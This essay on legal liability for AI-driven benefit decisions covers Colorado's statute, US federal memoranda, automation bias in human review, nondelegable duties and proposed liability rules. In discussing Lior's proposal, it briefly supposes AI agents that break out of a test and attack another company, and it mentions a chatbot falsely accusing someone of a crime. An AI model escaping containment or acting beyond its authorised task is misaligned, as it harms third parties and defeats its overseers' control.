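The statute may not cover the fraud score. It covers decisions about eligibility for public benefits but excludes activities related to fraud-prevention technology. The county would rely on the exclusion, and the recipient would reply that the county had decided her eligibility. The statute also defines a deployer as a person "doing business in Colorado", which does not clearly describe a county.

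The recipient could not sue under the statute anyway, because only the attorney general can enforce its duties. Until 2030, he must usually give an offender 60 days to fix the problem before he acts. Legislators gave his department $46,190 for the law in the 2026–27 budget year, assuming it would need less than half of one extra employee. Enforcement may also start late. When x.AI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged the old law, the attorney general agreed to delay enforcement, and the court's order also covers the replacement law. Enforcement was still suspended on October 8, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026).

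### US federal purchasing rules

In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget issued two memoranda, one on how US federal agencies use AI and the other on how they buy it. The strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. An agency must test such a system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, provide human oversight, and give people a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply or stop using the system, although an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement.

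The purchasing memorandum turns some of this into contract terms. Agencies must make sure they can monitor and evaluate the system throughout the contract, and vendors may not train their models on an agency's non-public data without the agency's consent. A further memorandum in December 2025 directed agencies that buy large language models to obtain documentation of the model and a way to report bad output.

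An agency that followed these rules could not say that its contract prevented it from testing. But the memoranda do not bind states or counties, which run most of the benefit systems that have ended up in court. Also, a person whose benefits an agency wrongly stopped generally cannot sue it for ignoring a memorandum.

### The reviewer in the moral crumple zone

All of these arrangements depend on someone checking the output. OpenAI's policy assigns that job to its customer, the integrator's contract assigns it to the county, and the county assigns it to a caseworker. Reed and colleagues see a clear risk that such reviewers will eventually approve what the AI suggests without exercising independent judgment.

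The term "moral crumple zone" comes from the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she explains that, unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the technology and the organisation behind it at the operator's expense. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators thought a valve had closed because a light on their panel had gone out, but the light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. The valve was stuck open, and early accounts blamed the operators. The caseworker is in a similar position, because her screen shows a fraud score although the software has found only two dates that do not match.

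In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies from around the world. Some banned fully automated decisions, some required that staff be free to depart from the algorithm, and others required "meaningful" human involvement. He concluded that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies make it easier to adopt faulty algorithms by giving a false sense of security. Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green would require it to show that the algorithm is appropriate and to produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works.

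Later experiments mostly support his view of reviewers' ability to catch errors. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists assess breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80 percent of scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20 percent when it was wrong. The most experienced fell from 82 to 46 percent. These specialists were looking directly at the evidence, which many caseworkers don't do.

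In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose job candidates with the help of simulated AI recommendations. Without recommendations, participants chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates. When the recommendations strongly favoured one group, participants followed them in up to 90 percent of cases.

People may defer to human experts in the same way. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands in which people followed an algorithm's advice no more than a human expert's. In one experiment, participants followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about an ethnic minority. This pattern did not appear among 1,345 civil servants tested shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, perhaps because the scandal had made them more alert to discrimination.

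Evidence from a real agency is also encouraging. For a time, a technical fault caused the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to show child-protection staff some incorrect risk scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga et al., 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault. Cheng and colleagues (2022) studied four years of decisions in the same office and found that the tool alone would have produced a 20-percentage-point gap between the investigation rates for Black and white children, which staff reduced to 9 points. Unlike the people in most experiments, the staff could draw on the caller's account and other records, and they had the authority to disagree with the tool.

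### Time, information and authority

Colorado's statute comes closest to defining a real review. The reviewer must be trained, have authority to change the decision, consider the available primary evidence, and not "default to the system output". She must also have enough information to understand the system's limitations and the main factors behind its result. Under the August draft of the rules, she would also have to give reasons specific to the evidence, and she could not use an automated system to help with the review. Where feasible, she should be neither the original decision-maker nor that person's subordinate, and managers could not steer her or retaliate against her. Crenshaw objects that the revised draft still requires more than the statute does. That is correct, but without protection from her managers, a reviewer might be unable to use her authority to disagree.

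California uses a similar test for a different purpose. Its rules, which also start on January 1, 2027, apply only when a company makes a significant decision without human involvement. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that involvement counts only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. A company can therefore avoid the rules by employing a reviewer who meets this test. This serves applicants well only if regulators check that the review happens, rather than accepting a job description as proof.

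Neither state's test sets a minimum review time, though the other conditions depend on it. If the county gives one caseworker a 40-hour week to review 2,000 flags, she has 72 seconds for each, but reading a file properly takes 15 minutes. Even if she is well trained, has the pay stub on her screen and is free to overrule the score, she will approve nearly everything.

The best reply to Green is that even poor review can be worth having. Reading all 2,000 files properly costs the county $20,000, and each wrongful flag the caseworker catches saves a recipient $2,500. She would cover the cost by catching eight of the 800 wrongful flags, or 1 percent. If she caught only 20 percent, as the least experienced radiologists did when given wrong suggestions, she would spare 160 people a total of $400,000. This leaves out any correct flags she overturned by mistake, but she would have to overturn a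 great many to change the result.

Green's objection still holds despite this arithmetic, because the harm from a weak review is mostly legal and political. A county with a reviewer may see less need to audit the score, and the other 640 people may be worse off in court. Wisconsin's judges upheld the use of a secret risk score partly because a human had formally made the decision, and the landlord's freedom to decide helped CoreLogic avoid liability for its screening report. A reviewer's signature after 72 seconds could help a vendor avoid liability in the same way.

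The county can check whether its review is real by counting how often reviewers overrule the score. Since two in five flags are wrong, a caseworker who reads the files should overturn about 800 flags. If the log records only ten, an investigator should start with the manager who allowed her 72 seconds per file.

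## Duties that cannot be handed to a contractor or a machine

The manager who allowed 72 seconds per file was careless, and the county is responsible for that. If the county had instead done everything a careful buyer would do and only the integrator had been careless, the county would usually have a good defence to a negligence claim, because someone who hires an independent contractor is generally not liable for the contractor's negligence. For example, if a homeowner picks a reputable roofer and he drops a tile on a passer-by, the roofer is liable rather than the homeowner.

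The Restatement (Second) of Torts is older than the Restatements on agency and products, but courts still cite it. It sets out this rule in section 409 and follows it with twenty sections of exceptions. In several of them the hirer has a nondelegable duty, which means the hirer can hand over the work but remains liable if the contractor is careless, even if the hirer chose the contractor well and could not have spotted the mistake.

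### A careful driver and a careless mechanic

In *Maloney v. Rath* (1968), the California Supreme Court held a driver liable for a brake failure even though it agreed that she had not been negligent. Ramona Rath's brakes failed as she pulled up behind Kathleen Maloney at a traffic light. A mechanic had overhauled them three months earlier and fitted a hydraulic hose so that it rubbed against a front wheel until it burst. Rath had no warning, and only a mechanic could have seen the problem. She was still liable because California's Vehicle Code required working brakes, and she could not pass that duty to her garage.

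Maloney had also asked the court to make drivers strictly liable for brake failures. The court refused because most accidents are more complicated than hers. If one car's brakes fail and the brake lights of the car in front have failed too, it is unclear who should be strictly liable to whom. A nondelegable duty avoids this problem because the claimant still has to show that somebody was negligent.

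The court thought it fair to make Rath pay because she benefited from the car and chose the mechanic. She could have insisted on a mechanic with enough money to cover his mistakes, or demanded an indemnity from him. Her insurance was also a proper cost of driving. All these reasons apply to the county, which chose the integrator and negotiated the contract, while the recipient had no say in either.

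The rules the court applied fit the county less well. Section 423 of the Restatement covers activities that threaten "a grave risk of serious bodily harm or death" if someone maintains the equipment badly. Section 424 covers precautions that a statute requires "for the safety of others". A rule requiring ten days' notice before a benefit cut is a precaution, but a court would have to stretch the word "safety" to cover rent money.

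### The school swimming lesson

In July 2000, a ten-year-old girl suffered a serious brain injury during a school swimming lesson in Essex. The swimming teacher and the lifeguard worked for a contractor, Direct Swimming Services. In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), the UK Supreme Court unanimously held that the council could owe her a nondelegable duty. A trial judge later found the teacher and the lifeguard negligent, so the council was liable.

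Lord Sumption set out five conditions for a duty that cannot be delegated, leaving aside an older group of cases about hazardous work and public highways. On the facts alleged, the pupil met all five, but a benefit recipient would have more difficulty meeting them.

| Lord Sumption's condition | The benefit recipient |
|---|---|
| The claimant is especially vulnerable, or depends on the defendant to protect her from injury | Arguably met, since she relies on the agency for rent and food |
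| An existing relationship places her in the defendant's custody, charge or care and implies a positive duty to protect her | Probably not met, since the agency controls her income but does not look after her |
| She has no control over how the defendant performs its duty | Met |
| The defendant has delegated an integral part of that duty, with the control over her that goes with it | Partly met, since the score drives the decision but staff formally make it |
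| The contractor was negligent in performing that very function | Met if the integrator carelessly failed to check how its product read dates |

The disabled people in Arkansas who lost care hours come closer to meeting the second condition, because they depended on the state's programme for help with washing and eating. Deciding how many hours someone needed was the state's own job, even if it only arranged and paid for the care itself. Its role therefore went beyond that of a council whose duty is merely to arrange children's transport to school, which Lord Sumption accepted is not liable for a careless taxi firm.

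Lord Sumption made two points in the judgment that would help the recipient. He said that a nondelegable duty can also arise when a statute requires a body to perform some function itself, and that an assumption of responsibility can cover economic loss as well as injury. But in an older case, *Jones v Department of Employment* (1989), the Court of Appeal held that an official who wrongly refused unemployment benefit owed the claimant no duty of care, partly because the claimant could appeal. That decision is an obstacle for the recipient because whether the agency could delegate a duty matters only if the duty exists.

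The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce accepts that a hospital's nondelegable duty to patients covers a developer's faulty diagnostic tool. This is because diagnosis is an integral part of the care the hospital trust has undertaken to provide, according to Mandagere's *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026). Mills & Reeve, a law firm, notes that the taskforce added its discussion of nondelegable duties after consulting on a draft that covered only vicarious liability. The taskforce's statement is guidance and does not bind judges, as Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) points out.

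### Contracting out a constitutional duty

The US Supreme Court relied on the same idea in *West v. Atkins* (1988), holding that a state kept its constitutional duty to treat prisoners after hiring an outside doctor. The ruling let the prisoner sue the doctor, but it did not make the state pay for the doctor's mistakes, because section 1983 does not impose vicarious liability.

A county can still be liable for a contractor's policies if it lets the contractor make the final decisions. A federal appeals court said so in *Ancata v. Prison Health Services* (1985), calling the county's duty nondelegable in this sense. Anthony Ancata had died of leukaemia after a private company refused to have him properly examined in a Florida jail. The benefit recipient could use the same reasoning. If the county stops payments whenever the integrator's rule produces a high score, that rule has arguably become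 the county's own policy, which a damages claim under *Monell* requires.

Federal Medicaid law keeps responsibility in one place by requiring each state to name a single agency to run its programme. In North Carolina, a judge ordered a contractor to restore services it had reduced for disabled people. The state agency accepted the order, but the contractor appealed. In *K.C. v. Shipman* (2013), a federal appeals court dismissed the appeal because the decision whether to appeal belonged to the agency.

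### When nobody was careless

A nondelegable duty does not help an injured person if everyone took reasonable care. *Clark v. Dziabas*, a companion case to *Maloney*, also involved a brake failure. A line had burst where someone had once repaired it with solder. An expert called the work "very amateurish", but the California Supreme Court (1968) noted that there was no evidence of who had done it or when. The court gave the car's owner a chance to prove that the defect was already there when he bought the car and that a reasonable inspection afterwards would have missed it. If he proved both, neither he nor any mechanic he had hired would have been negligent, and he would owe nothing.

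*Clark* makes proof easier for claimants, because the owner had to show that nobody was careless. But it also exposes a gap that matters for software, because whoever soldered the brake line before the sale was presumably careless, yet the owner had not hired that person to look after his brakes. The county could likewise argue that it hired the integrator to score its recipients but never hired the developer, whose document reader was faulty before the county had heard of it.

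English law on workplace injuries once had the same gap. In *Davie v New Merton Board Mills* (1959), a piece of metal broke off a tool and entered a worker's eye. The House of Lords held that his employer was not liable because it had bought the tool from a reputable supplier and could not have discovered the flaw. Parliament reversed this result in 1969. An employer is now treated as negligent if a third party's fault made the equipment defective, though the worker must still show that someone was at fault.

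Suppose the Essex pool had replaced its lifeguard with a camera system that detects drowning swimmers, and the system missed the girl. A lifeguard who missed her would be negligent and the council would be liable, but software cannot be negligent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says an AI agent "can owe nothing, so the duty must be relocated". If the developer had tested the system well and the council had installed it properly, the girl might have no claim, even though the system had the same job as the lifeguard and failed in the same way.

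We can test this by changing the example of the county's fraud score. Suppose everyone tests the software thoroughly and caseworkers open each file, but a payroll company starts printing dates with the day first without telling anyone. A worker's pay stub for March 4 now reads 4/3. The software and the caseworker both read this as April 3, as any careful American reader would. The same 800 people lose the same $2 million, though nobody in the AI supply chain has been careless.

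In the payroll case, the records are complete and show that everyone behaved well. This differs from a case in which someone was careless but the records no longer show who. Courts already have tools for missing evidence. Mandagere describes the English principle of "claimant benevolence", under which a judge reads the claimant's evidence generously if the defendant's own breach made the claim hard to prove. If the integrator should have kept a version log and did not, a court could resolve the doubt against it.

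### Proposals for the careful case

Some proposals would fill this gap, and others would only narrow it. The American Law Institute, which publishes the Restatements, has started drafting principles on *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, based on existing tort doctrine. The last column of the table shows whether the 800 recipients would be paid in the careful version, assuming a court or statute allowed claims for financial loss.

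| Rule | What triggers liability | Who pays | Fault required | Careful version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing nondelegable duty | A contractor does the duty-holder's work carelessly | The duty-holder | The contractor's | Not paid |
| Human standard for software | Software does something that would be careless in a person | The organisation using it | None by any person | Not paid |
| Vicarious liability for AI | Software causes harm while doing its job | Whoever has most control over it | None, on a broad reading | Paid |
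| Duty to understand or not deploy | An organisation uses a system it cannot explain or test | The deployer | Breach of that duty | Not paid |
| Common enterprise | The system causes harm | Everyone in the enterprise, jointly | None | Paid |

The human standard rests on the principle that people "should not be able to obtain a reduced duty of care" by replacing a human agent with an AI one, as Yale law professors Ayres and Balkin (2024) write in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*. An expert group advising the European Commission similarly recommended in 2019 that an organisation be liable for software that does a human assistant's job wherever it would have been liable for the assistant. Once machines outperform people, the group would compare the software with other available technology rather than with a human.

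This rule works well in the original county case. A clerk whose job is to read American pay stubs would be careless to read 3/4 as April 3. The software made the same mistake, so the county would owe the $2 million however carefully the engineers had worked. In the payroll version, a careful clerk would also have misread the date, so the recipients would get nothing. The rule is meant only to ensure that they are no worse off than if people had done the work, and they would not be.

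Ayres and Balkin do not apply their principle consistently. When a chatbot falsely accuses someone of a crime, they would ask whether its designers took reasonable care. They reject a comparison with a careless journalist because a language model does not check sources before it writes. A careful designer could then escape liability for a false statement that would make a journalist liable. This may be sensible for a general-purpose chatbot, but a newspaper that replaced its reporters with a chatbot would reduce its duty in the way Ayres and Balkin object to.

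The English taskforce rejects vicarious liability for AI, but Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, would adapt the doctrine to cover it. Employers are usually not liable for what an employee does on a private errand, which the law calls a frolic. Lior argues that software has no private errands. Even software that pursues the wrong goal is doing the job its principal gave it. On this view, a developer whose agents broke out of a test and attacked another company could not argue that the agents had acted outside the scope of their work.

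Lior identifies the principal as whoever can most influence the software through monitoring, supervision and guidance. This is often the developer at first, and increasingly the operator as use spreads. If several parties share control, each owes the claimant the full amount. In the county case, the integrator can change the scoring rule and the county can ignore the score, so both would probably count as principals. The recipients could then collect the whole $2 million from either, apparently even in the payroll version. Lior's proposal is much closer to strict liability than its name suggests, because it ties responsibility to the harm rather than to anyone's carelessness.

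Other writers borrow from agency law more cautiously. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that a principal is liable for negligently selecting, training or supervising an agent, and suggests a comparable rule for those who design, deploy and supervise AI agents. Under such a rule, a county that did these things carefully would owe nothing. Gervais and Nay's *The Phantom Agent* (2026) proposes factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional. It argues that attributing the conduct to people and companies achieves what supporters of legal personhood for AI want, without making software a legal person. The proposal would help most with rules that require intent, such as those against fraud, and would help little when a system misreads a date.

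### Understand the system or do not use it

A legislature could prohibit deployers from using systems they cannot explain or test, and let injured people claim compensation when a deployer breaks the rule. The federal credit regulator's withdrawn circular took this approach to lenders, though it created no new claim for compensation. In the original county case, the agency never learned how the software produced its scores or how often they were wrong, so under such a law it would owe the $2 million. In the payroll version, it had tested the system and could explain every decision, so it would owe nothing.

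It is hard to decide what counts as understanding an AI system. Nobody can fully explain why a large language model produced a particular answer, so a strict duty to understand would ban most current AI from public offices. A workable duty would cover things an agency can find out, such as which records the system uses, how often it is wrong and the main reason for each decision.

Tschider (2024), in *Humans Outside the Loop*, argues that AI developers use contracts and human reviewers to shield themselves from liability, so that a user who cannot understand the product ends up taking the blame for it. She proposes a statutory duty that would shift liability to those who design, test and govern the system, and would give injured people a right to sue. The statute would cover the integrator and perhaps the developer, but a county that ignored its own files might bear too little liability unless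 it kept a duty of its own.

Blycha and colleagues would instead attach AI systems in regulated professions to a named, registered person, and extend the profession's insurance and disciplinary rules to the systems' work. That person would perform her duty in advance by setting limits on the system's work, and would decide the cases it refers to her. This is better than asking her to approve 2,000 scores in a week, but it could still make her a more official scapegoat unless the insurance actually pays and she can refuse to register a system she does not trust.

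### Laws that keep the decision with a person

Health insurance has some of the clearest enacted limits on handing decisions to software. Since January 1, 2025, California's Senate Bill 1120 has prohibited health plans from letting AI deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or other qualified professional must make that decision. The law also covers plans that work through a contractor, so an insurer cannot avoid it by outsourcing the decision. In 2025, Texas passed a similar restriction barring companies that review claims from using automated systems to make adverse decisions.

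These laws are stricter than *Maloney* because they make the decision itself nondelegable, whereas Rath was free to let a mechanic do all the work. But California's law leaves enforcement mainly to regulators and does not specify who compensates a patient who goes without care. A physician could also formally comply while signing hundreds of denials an hour. Federal rules for Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of public health insurance for older Americans, are closer to the ordinary doctrine, because the insurer keeps "ultimate responsibility" for meeting its obligations to the government regardless of its arrangements with contractors.

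An insurer can also give up the right to delegate by promising not to. In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, families alleged that the insurer used an algorithm called nH Predict to cut off care in nursing facilities. UnitedHealth's policy documents said that clinical staff and physicians would make such decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge allowed the families' claims for breach of contract to continue, without deciding whether the allegations were true.

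Under Britain's *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer must compensate the victim without proof that anyone was careless. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, including the manufacturer. The victim makes one claim and leaves the dispute about the cause to the companies that understand the technology. Nothing comparable exists for people who lose benefits because of software, but the same arrangement could work for them, since benefit agencies keep records of what each person should have received.

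### Making the whole chain pay

Self-driving cars also led Vladeck to the idea of a common enterprise. *Machines Without Principals* (2014) treats ordinary machines as instruments of the people and companies behind them, who can answer for what the machines do. Vladeck thought fully autonomous machines might be different, because they could cause accidents in which no one could find a human error. He proposed that the companies that built the car share strict liability, so that a victim would not have to work out which of them had caused the crash. He borrowed the idea from consumer protection law, where closely connected companies can be liable for one another's conduct.

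Benny Chan applies common enterprise liability to medicine in *Applying a Common Enterprise Theory of Liability to Clinical AI Systems* (2022). Physicians, hospitals and the makers of clinical AI would be strictly liable as one enterprise. Chan expects this to help patients recover compensation and to give everyone involved a strong reason to take care. The approach makes sense where they are all treating the same patient. But a company that sells a document reader through a standard web interface, and has never heard of the county, is not in a common enterprise with the county in any ordinary sense.

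Including the developer anyway would raise the same problem as under product liability, because the developer earns so little from the county's work. Limiting the enterprise to the integrator and the county would avoid this problem, and all 800 people would still be paid in both versions. Borderline cases could follow the rule for component makers, under which a developer would be part of the enterprise if it helped adapt its reader to benefit files.

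A fund is the other way to spread the cost. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* points to the American vaccine injury programme, which is funded by a tax on each dose. About 60 percent of its awards come from settlements in which the government has not concluded that the vaccine caused the injury. Under the earlier assumption of a 20 percent chance of a $2 million loss, a levy of $8 for each of the county's 50,000 recipients would cover the expected cost of $400,000. But a flat levy would give a careless integrator no reason to improve, so the fund would need to charge more for systems with worse records.

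### The accurate report in Connecticut

These rules are less help to Carmen Arroyo, whose son was turned away because of a pending shoplifting charge. The screening report was accurate and the landlord had chosen the filters, so no contractor had been careless and the software had not malfunctioned. A human researcher following the same instructions would have returned the same record.

In *Meyer v. Holley* (2003), the US Supreme Court rejected a broad nondelegable duty not to discriminate. An interracial couple alleged that a salesman had prevented them from buying a house, and they sued the man who owned and ran the estate agency. The Court held that the Fair Housing Act provides for ordinary vicarious liability and nothing broader. The agency could be liable for its salesman's conduct, but its owner could not be held liable on the basis of a special duty to protect buyers. Arroyo's landlord,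 however, was liable for its own policy if that policy was unlawful, without any need for a nondelegable duty.

Under Lior's test, the landlord would be the principal because it controlled the settings. Common enterprise liability would include CoreLogic, but that would make a vendor pay for a customer's lawful use of accurate information, which is close to what the Second Circuit refused to do. The duty to understand would help most, provided it applied to the person who made the decision and not just to the company. If a statute had required the on-site manager to see the record before refusing Mikhail, the shoplifting charge would have come to light in April instead of December.

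### Who bears the cost

These duties could be expensive for small deployers. In *Woodland*, a judge in the court below worried about a "chilling effect" on schools' willingness to offer activities their own staff could not provide, according to UKSC Blog's *Case comment Woodland*. The UK Supreme Court agreed that judges should be careful about burdening public services but did not think this burden unreasonable. Until fairly recently, a school's own employees would have done most of the work it now contracts out, and the school would have been vicariously liable for them. The nondelegable duty preserves that protection. The same reasoning applies to a benefits office that replaces clerks with software, at least to the extent that the office would have been liable for the clerks.

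Small integrators have a different problem. *AI liability*, by the law firm A&O Shearman, calls application developers the "squeezed middle" because their customers may insist on protection that the developers of the underlying models will not give them. Under Roman law, according to Mukherjee and Chang's *Operational Agency* (2026), a master who gave a slave a fund to manage was liable for the slave's related dealings only up to the value of the fund, unless he had ordered the transaction himself. A legislature could similarly cap a small company's liability at a compulsory insured sum. With a cap of $1 million, though, the 800 recipients would get only half their money back unless the county paid the rest.

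Insurance is the usual answer to worries about cost. Lior notes that Munich Re and Vouch already offer cover for AI risks, and that insurers can encourage their customers to behave carefully. An insurer that expected an untested fraud score to cause a $400,000 loss would charge at least that much to cover it, and far less after an audit, so even a manager who had never thought about the risk would see it in the price. But some insurers are moving away from covering AI. Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, has published optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. If many insurers adopt them, requiring insurance could keep small agencies from using AI at all.

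Making the deployer pay could also give the developer less reason to be careful. The standard reply is that the deployer can recover the money from whoever was at fault. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) predicts that hospital trusts will need robust indemnities in their contracts to do this. English law also allows a contribution claim without a contract, but only against someone who is liable to the victim for the same damage. A developer may well be liable to a patient injured by its diagnostic tool, but probably not to a benefit recipient whom its reader costs $2,500, since negligence rarely covers purely financial loss. The county would then have to recover the money under its contract with the integrator, up to the cap in that contract.

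Contribution is therefore a weaker answer for benefits than for hospitals, unless lawmakers also give recipients a direct claim against the supplier. Even then, the supplier may be bankrupt. If the county pays $2 million and is entitled to recover all of it from an integrator that has no money, the county bears the loss. Without the nondelegable duty, the loss would fall on the 800 recipients, who had no chance to check the integrator's finances before the county signed. Requiring suppliers to disclose test results would help the county more than a lawsuit afterwards, because it can only choose a careful supplier if it can tell which ones are careful.

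The law also has to specify who bears an AI system's share of the blame. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), mock jurors first divided fault among the people involved and the AI system, then did so again without the system as an option. In one scenario, three jurors initially assigned 10 percent to the victim, 40 to the deployer, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. If the deployer answered for the system, its share would rise to 55 percent. The study uses the term "blame leakage" for the system's blame that ends up elsewhere. A juror who spread the 15 points in proportion would raise the victim's share to almost 12 percent, which would cost her about $1,800 on a $100,000 claim. A clear rule that the deployer answers for its software would prevent that.

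A serious objection to strict liability for AI alone is that it could discourage agencies from using software that is better than people. Suppose clerks wrongly stop 30 people's benefits in every 1,000 files, six of them through carelessness, while software wrongly stops ten. If the county pays $2,500 for each careless clerk error and each software error of any kind, the clerks cost it $15,000 and the software $25,000. The county would save $10,000 by using clerks, but 20 more people would wrongly lose their benefits. If it had to refund every wrongly stopped benefit, the clerks would cost $75,000 and the software still $25,000. For benefits, a refund rule that ignores the technology therefore seems better than any of the special rules for AI, and it would also pay the recipients in the payroll case. For professionals, liability may instead encourage the use of AI. The English taskforce suggests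 that a solicitor could be negligent for not advising a client to consider AI tools for reviewing a large volume of documents.

None of these rules helps a claimant against a government that has not agreed to be sued. The US Federal Tort Claims Act allows negligence claims against the federal government for the acts of its employees, but not for those of its contractors. In *Logue v. United States* (1973), a federal prisoner killed himself in a county jail that held him under contract, and the Supreme Court held that the federal government was not liable for the jail staff's negligence. He depended on his jailers as much as the prisoner in *West* did, but the Act did not cover them because they worked for a contractor.

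Legislatures can change this without a theory of AI. Section 815.4 of California's Government Code makes a public body liable for its independent contractor's wrongs whenever a private person would be. A California county therefore could not defeat the recipient's claim just by showing that the integrator was a separate company. The recipient would still have to prove that the integrator was negligent and identify a duty that covers the $2,500 loss.
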